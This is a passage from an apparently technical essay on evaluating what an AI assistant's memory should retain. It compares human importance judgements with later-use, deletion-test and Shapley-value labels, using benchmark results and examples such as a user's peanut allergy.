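Length might have moved the other way. One instruction is to give the full answer and add a short piece of correct information, and another is to add a false piece. Both make the answer longer, whether or not people agree that the addition is true. Yotkova and colleagues repeated the calculation with human labels only for CAP, so their result does not cover cues like length.

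Although the overall change was small, the average CAP score of partial answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 83.6 with the specification labels to 78.0 with the human labels. The choice of answers made more difference than the choice of labels. With specification labels, CAP ranked 84.9% of pairs correctly on the checked answers but only 77.7% on the full test set. The checked answers seem to be easier for CAP, and if they were also easier for people to classify, the kappa of 0.78 overstates agreement on the rest.

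Yotkova and colleagues also had people classify 2,997 answers that three models wrote without being told which class to aim for. Only 17 (0.6%) were contradictory, compared with about one in eight in the generated data. Contradictory answers are among the easiest to tell from correct ones, so the spectrum effect probably inflates CAP's measured performance on the generated data.

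## Can later usefulness replace a judgement of importance?

Later-use labels mark a turn as important if a later question, action or event required it. A researcher can use them instead of asking people what an assistant should remember. For example, the turn "It's in the blue folder" gets a positive label if the user later asks where the contract is.

Later usefulness and judged importance give different labels for facts that are rarely needed but serious. Suppose 50 users each mention a peanut allergy, and each has a 2% chance of making a request in the next three months that the allergy affects. A reader would probably call all 50 turns important. Labelling by later use would mark an average of one turn as positive, with a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of marking none. A system trained on those later-use labels would learn that allergies are hardly ever worth storing.

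The reader doesn't expect the allergy to come up. She is thinking about what happens if it does. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, combine the two considerations for the simple case in which each decision depends on one stored record:

value of record j = E[c_j D_j]

D_j is 1 if a later decision needs the record and 0 otherwise, and c_j is the loss that having the record avoids. The value is therefore the chance of needing the record times the average loss it prevents when needed. With some invented numbers:

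| Information | Chance of being needed | Loss if missing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Contract is in the blue folder | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| Preferred date format | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |

A yes-or-no later-use label records D and ignores c, so on average it puts these three in the opposite order.

Chen and Cheng show in a simulation that changing only the losses from mistakes can change what an agent should keep. The agent had room for one of two notes, one about refunds for online purchases and one about refunds for shop purchases. When the researchers swapped which kind of mistake caused the larger loss, a policy that learned from the losses its actions caused changed its choice in 243 of 400 cases, while a policy that learned only from its prediction errors never did. The first policy's total loss was lower, but the difference was too uncertain to establish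 which policy was better.

### Turning benchmark questions into labels

Few researchers have records of what real users later needed, so many use benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval. For each question, these benchmarks list the parts of the history that support the right answer, called the gold evidence.

Lia and Mazumder turn this evidence into keep-or-drop labels. For LoCoMo, they pool all the questions about a conversation and label a turn positive if it is evidence for at least one of them. For example, a speaker's remark about researching adoption agencies is positive because one question is about what she researched. About 24% of the 5,882 turns are positive. For LongMemEval, they label whole sessions, so one useful sentence can make a long session positive. About 5% of the sessions for each question are positive.

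They calculate the ROC AUC separately for each group and then take a plain average:

macro-AUC = (1/|G|) Σ AUC_g

A group is a conversation in LoCoMo and a question in LongMemEval. Suppose one conversation has 200 positive and 600 negative turns and an AUC of 0.60, while another has 20 and 60 and an AUC of 0.90. The macro-AUC weights them equally and is 0.75. Weighting by the number of pairs would give 0.60, because the longer conversation has 100 times as many pairs. Since each AUC is computed within a group, a signal doesn't score higher for distinguishing talkative users from terse ones. But LoCoMo has only ten conversations, so its macro-AUC is an average of only ten values.

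| How the method ranks the history | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent first | 0.478 | 0.527 |
| Most typical wording first | 0.414 | 0.752 |
| Learned from the words | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| Learned from the words and six simple features | 0.829 | 0.708 |

Recency is close to useless here, as it was on the 483 generated turns. The six simple features, which include length and position, add 0.047 on LoCoMo and 0.022 on LongMemEval beyond what the words provide. Typical wording is the best signal on one benchmark and worse than chance on the other, so the ranking of signals depends on the data even with later-use labels.

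A better AUC also doesn't guarantee better answers. When each method kept 20% of the history, the full learned method led the others on LoCoMo but not on LongMemEval. There, a model answered 29.6% of questions correctly with the learned method's selection, 33.8% with the most typical sessions, and 24.2% with the whole history. The whole history contains all the gold evidence, so the model must have had trouble using it.

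Lia and Mazumder also tried labelling turns without gold evidence, marking a turn positive if it contained at least 40% of the content words in some later answer. This rule marks 66% of LoCoMo turns as positive, compared with 24% in the gold evidence. A scorer trained on these labels still reached 0.769 against the gold labels. They concede that a label based on reuse misses anything important that nobody mentions or acts on again. Their clearest example is a constraint that the system follows without mentioning it. If a user says "Never call me before nine" and the assistant never does, the log may contain no sign that the instruction mattered.

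Later use is easier to establish when an agent operates software. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, an agent that has lost its login token can't make the next call. Lia and Mazumder labelled a step positive if at least three later steps reused an identifier it introduced. With a limited memory, an agent using their method completed 41.1% of 168 tasks, compared with 34.5% when keeping only the latest steps and 44.0% when keeping everything.

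### Why the future question has to stay hidden

An assistant must decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. In *Learning What to Remember* (2026), Chen and Cheng measured how much difference it makes to know the question in advance. They used 479 LongMemEval questions, each with about 500 turns of history, let every policy keep 30% of the turns, and measured how much of the gold evidence each policy kept.

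One policy kept the turns most similar in meaning to a goal. It kept 97.9% of the evidence when the goal was the question itself, but only 28.6% when the goal was the topic of the current session, which the assistant would know at the time. Random selection would keep 30%.

| Policy | Evidence kept, question visible | Evidence kept, question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the goal | 97.9% | 28.6% |
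| Similarity to what the user usually talks about | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Four factors, equal weights | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Four factors, learned weights | 99.3% | 77.0% |
| Recency | not applicable | 36.8% |

The 97.9% measures retrieval. The question defines the gold evidence, so a policy that sees the question has most of the information it needs to find that evidence. If a user asks in June, "What am I allergic to?", a search can easily find the turn about peanuts. But the assistant had to decide in March whether to keep that turn, before it knew the question, and only the hidden-question column measures that decision. If the assistant dropped the turn in March, no search in June can bring it back.

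The 77.0% measures only whether the evidence survived, because Chen and Cheng didn't use a model to answer the questions. They also set three of their seven planned factors to zero, including one for how much a memory helps with tasks, because they lacked the data to calculate them.

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) found an even larger drop with health facts and other personal details. The study tested the cache of internal state that a model keeps to avoid reprocessing a conversation. In each of 100 constructed conversations, the user mentions two facts in passing, such as a drug allergy and an emergency contact. With the full cache, the model recalled 97% of the facts. When the cache was cut to 20% of its size, recall under the two best methods was 83% and 87% if the question was available when choosing what to cut, but 1% and 0% if it was hidden.

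Another method had a ROC AUC of 0.70 for the health fact with the question hidden, and it also recalled nothing. An AUC of 0.70 means that the fact outranked about 70% of the 161 blocks in the full cache, which puts it around 48th. The small cache held 32 blocks, but about 25 of those were reserved for the start of the conversation and the most recent text, so it kept only the seven highest-scoring blocks from the rest. Recall rose to 43% when the cache kept 40% of the blocks and to 80% when it kept 60%. A method with a respectable AUC can therefore still fail completely at the only cache size that is practical for an assistant.

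### Deleting a memory to see whether it mattered

Gold evidence supports an answer, but the assistant might have answered correctly without it. A deletion test checks this by removing one memory and asking the question again. With R for the score, the effect of memory i is:

D_i = R(all memories) − R(all memories except i)

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, use such tests to train a model that manages an agent's memory. They found that ordinary questions rarely give a clear result. On real LoCoMo questions, the model answered wrongly only 5.2% of the time after they removed the evidence turn, compared with 1.3% before. Other turns often contained nearly the same information. They estimate how many repetitions it would take to detect so small a difference reliably when 5% of judgements are wrong:

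n ≥ (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.039² ≈ 340

They therefore had a model write questions that each depended on one turn, and screened them with three checks. The answering model had to fail without the conversation, succeed with only the key turn, and fail with everything except that turn. Removing the key turn led to a wrong answer on 71.5% of the questions with one check in place, and on 98.7% with all three.

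The third check is almost the same as the final test, so we would expect a figure near 100%. The retest, which took the majority of three new answers, mainly shows that the result is repeatable. The screening also rejected over 40% of the candidate questions, and it must reject any question about a fact that the user states clearly twice. Someone with a dangerous allergy may well mention it more than once, so the cleanest deletion tests leave out some of the facts users thought worth repeating.

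The memory system rewrites these turns as entries, sometimes merging several turns or splitting one. When Jia and colleagues deleted the entry that held the key fact, 68% of the answers changed from right to wrong. They attribute most of the other 32% to duplicates or near-duplicates in the store, and give those entries partial credit instead of treating them as useless.

### Memories that hide each other

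Suppose the store contains "Allergic to peanuts" and "Avoids satay because of a peanut allergy". Either entry is enough to keep the user safe, so deleting one alone changes nothing and both get a score of zero. A system that then discards everything with a score of zero will lose its record of the allergy.

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for two harmful memories that do the same damage, and the arithmetic is the same for useful ones. Its remedy is the Shapley value from game theory. It is calculated by adding the memories one at a time in a random order, recording how much each improves the result, and averaging over many orders. Whichever allergy entry comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first half the time, so each gets ½.

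Deletion makes the opposite mistake when two memories are useful only together. "Use the second address" needs the list of addresses, and the list doesn't show which address to use. Deleting either one ruins the answer, so each gets full credit for the same success. The Shapley value again gives each ½. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, since even ten memories can form 1,024 sets, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from a sample of the orders in which memories can be added.

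Counting successes in ordinary logs takes much less work, but the results are easier to misread. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) scores a memory by how often the agent succeeds when it retrieves that memory. In one simulation, a useful memory and a nearly useless one always appeared together, and both scored about 0.49. Their scores differed clearly only when the useful one appeared alone in about 30% of episodes. In another simulation, the agent retrieved some excellent memories only for hard tasks, which it usually failed anyway. The scores then correlated at −0.33 with true usefulness, so following them would have been worse than guessing.

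*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that logs can't determine the value of any memory if the agent retrieves the same number of memories every time. For example, in a simple additive model where every run uses five memories, raising each memory's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.5 predicts the same results. The logs may still rank the memories in that model, but they can't show whether any of them helps.

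### When a needed fact looks unused

In Jia and colleagues' store, 74.6% of the entries never came up in a search, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. These entries contributed nothing to that system's answers to those questions, but they may still have been worth keeping.

*Keep It InMind* (2026) describes memory systems that nearly always recall a fact when asked for it directly. When a request depended on the fact without naming it, the fact reached the answering model in at most 12% of runs. One system could state that the user had a tree-nut allergy, yet it recommended macarons, which are usually made with almonds. A log of that exchange would show the allergy as unused, and a deletion test would give it a score of zero, because deleting it from memory would not have made the advice worse. To avoid underrating such facts, a researcher has to base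 the label on what a good answer requires, even if the system failed to use it.

The result also depends on the model that answers. Jia and colleagues present their labels as valid for one model with fixed settings. When they repeated the three checks on 200 questions with a model from a different family, the two models agreed on 93.5%. A stronger model might work out the allergy from a remark about satay, which would make the turn that states it outright seem unnecessary.

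Jia and colleagues also compared a manual importance score with the measured effect of deleting an entry, and found a correlation of −0.07. The manual scores could still be right, because deleting an important entry has no effect if the entry has a duplicate, and deleting a trivial one has a large effect if a question happens to be about it.

### Who decides what the later questions ask

Later-use labels lose much of their independence when the later questions are generated too. If a model wrote follow-up questions for the 483 turns in the agent-memory study, its instructions would determine which turns were needed, so the labels would still come from a specification, just one step later. Zhu and colleagues planted six types of fact and then asked about them. This is a sound way to test whether a fact survives, but it can't measure how often real users need such facts.

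Questions written with more care still reflect someone's choices. Of the 100 LongMemEval questions that Jia and colleagues used for training, 27 combine information from several sessions, 26 concern dates or the order of events, 11 ask about something the assistant said, and only six are about preferences. That mix may help explain why the learned weights in *Learning What to Remember* favour the user's statements over the assistant's. An agent that mostly drafts documents might need weights that favour the assistant's statements.

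What is worth storing can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Jia and colleagues' system answered 77.5% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, where they had trained it, and 58.4% on LongMemEval. They then rewrote the rules for what each part of the memory should contain, guided by the LongMemEval training questions, and accuracy on LongMemEval rose to 71.2% without retraining.

### Choosing the reference

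Later use can serve as the only reference when needs are frequent, mistakes are about equally serious, and the record includes the outcomes. An agent that reuses login tokens and file names comes close to meeting these conditions. But the record needs to be checked first, because outcomes may be missing. In a simulation of factory quality control in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, routine logs recorded a batch's quality only if someone had retested it, so 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and stored information had no recorded outcome.

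Human judgement should be the reference for information that is rarely needed but serious, for constraints that leave no trace when the assistant follows them, and for a new assistant that has no history of use. Zhu and colleagues also give a practical reason. They had a model pick out lasting facts from the conversation and store them separately, which raised recall of the allergy from zero to 51%. The remaining failures occurred because the model hadn't picked out the fact, so its judgement when writing to the store now limited recall.

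A general assistant needs both measures of later usefulness and judgements of importance. The team can use logs from many users to estimate how often people need a given kind of information, which a reader can only guess. People can judge how much harm forgetting it would do. The team can then multiply frequency by harm, as in Chen and Cheng's formula, but it first has to convert the ratings into amounts of harm, because a rating of 5 for an allergy doesn't mean five times the harm of a 1. The harm also depends on what the assistant does when it forgets. In 196 of the 198 failures that Zhu and colleagues examined, the assistant asked the user for the fact again, which is a nuisance but much safer than recommending a drug without knowing about the allergy.

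A team evaluating a signal such as length should calculate its AUC against each kind of label on the same real turns before combining the labels. If length predicts human ratings well but later use poorly, the team should read the turns where the labels disagree. Long turns about allergies would support the human ratings, while long stories about weddings would suggest that the raters mistook detail for importance.
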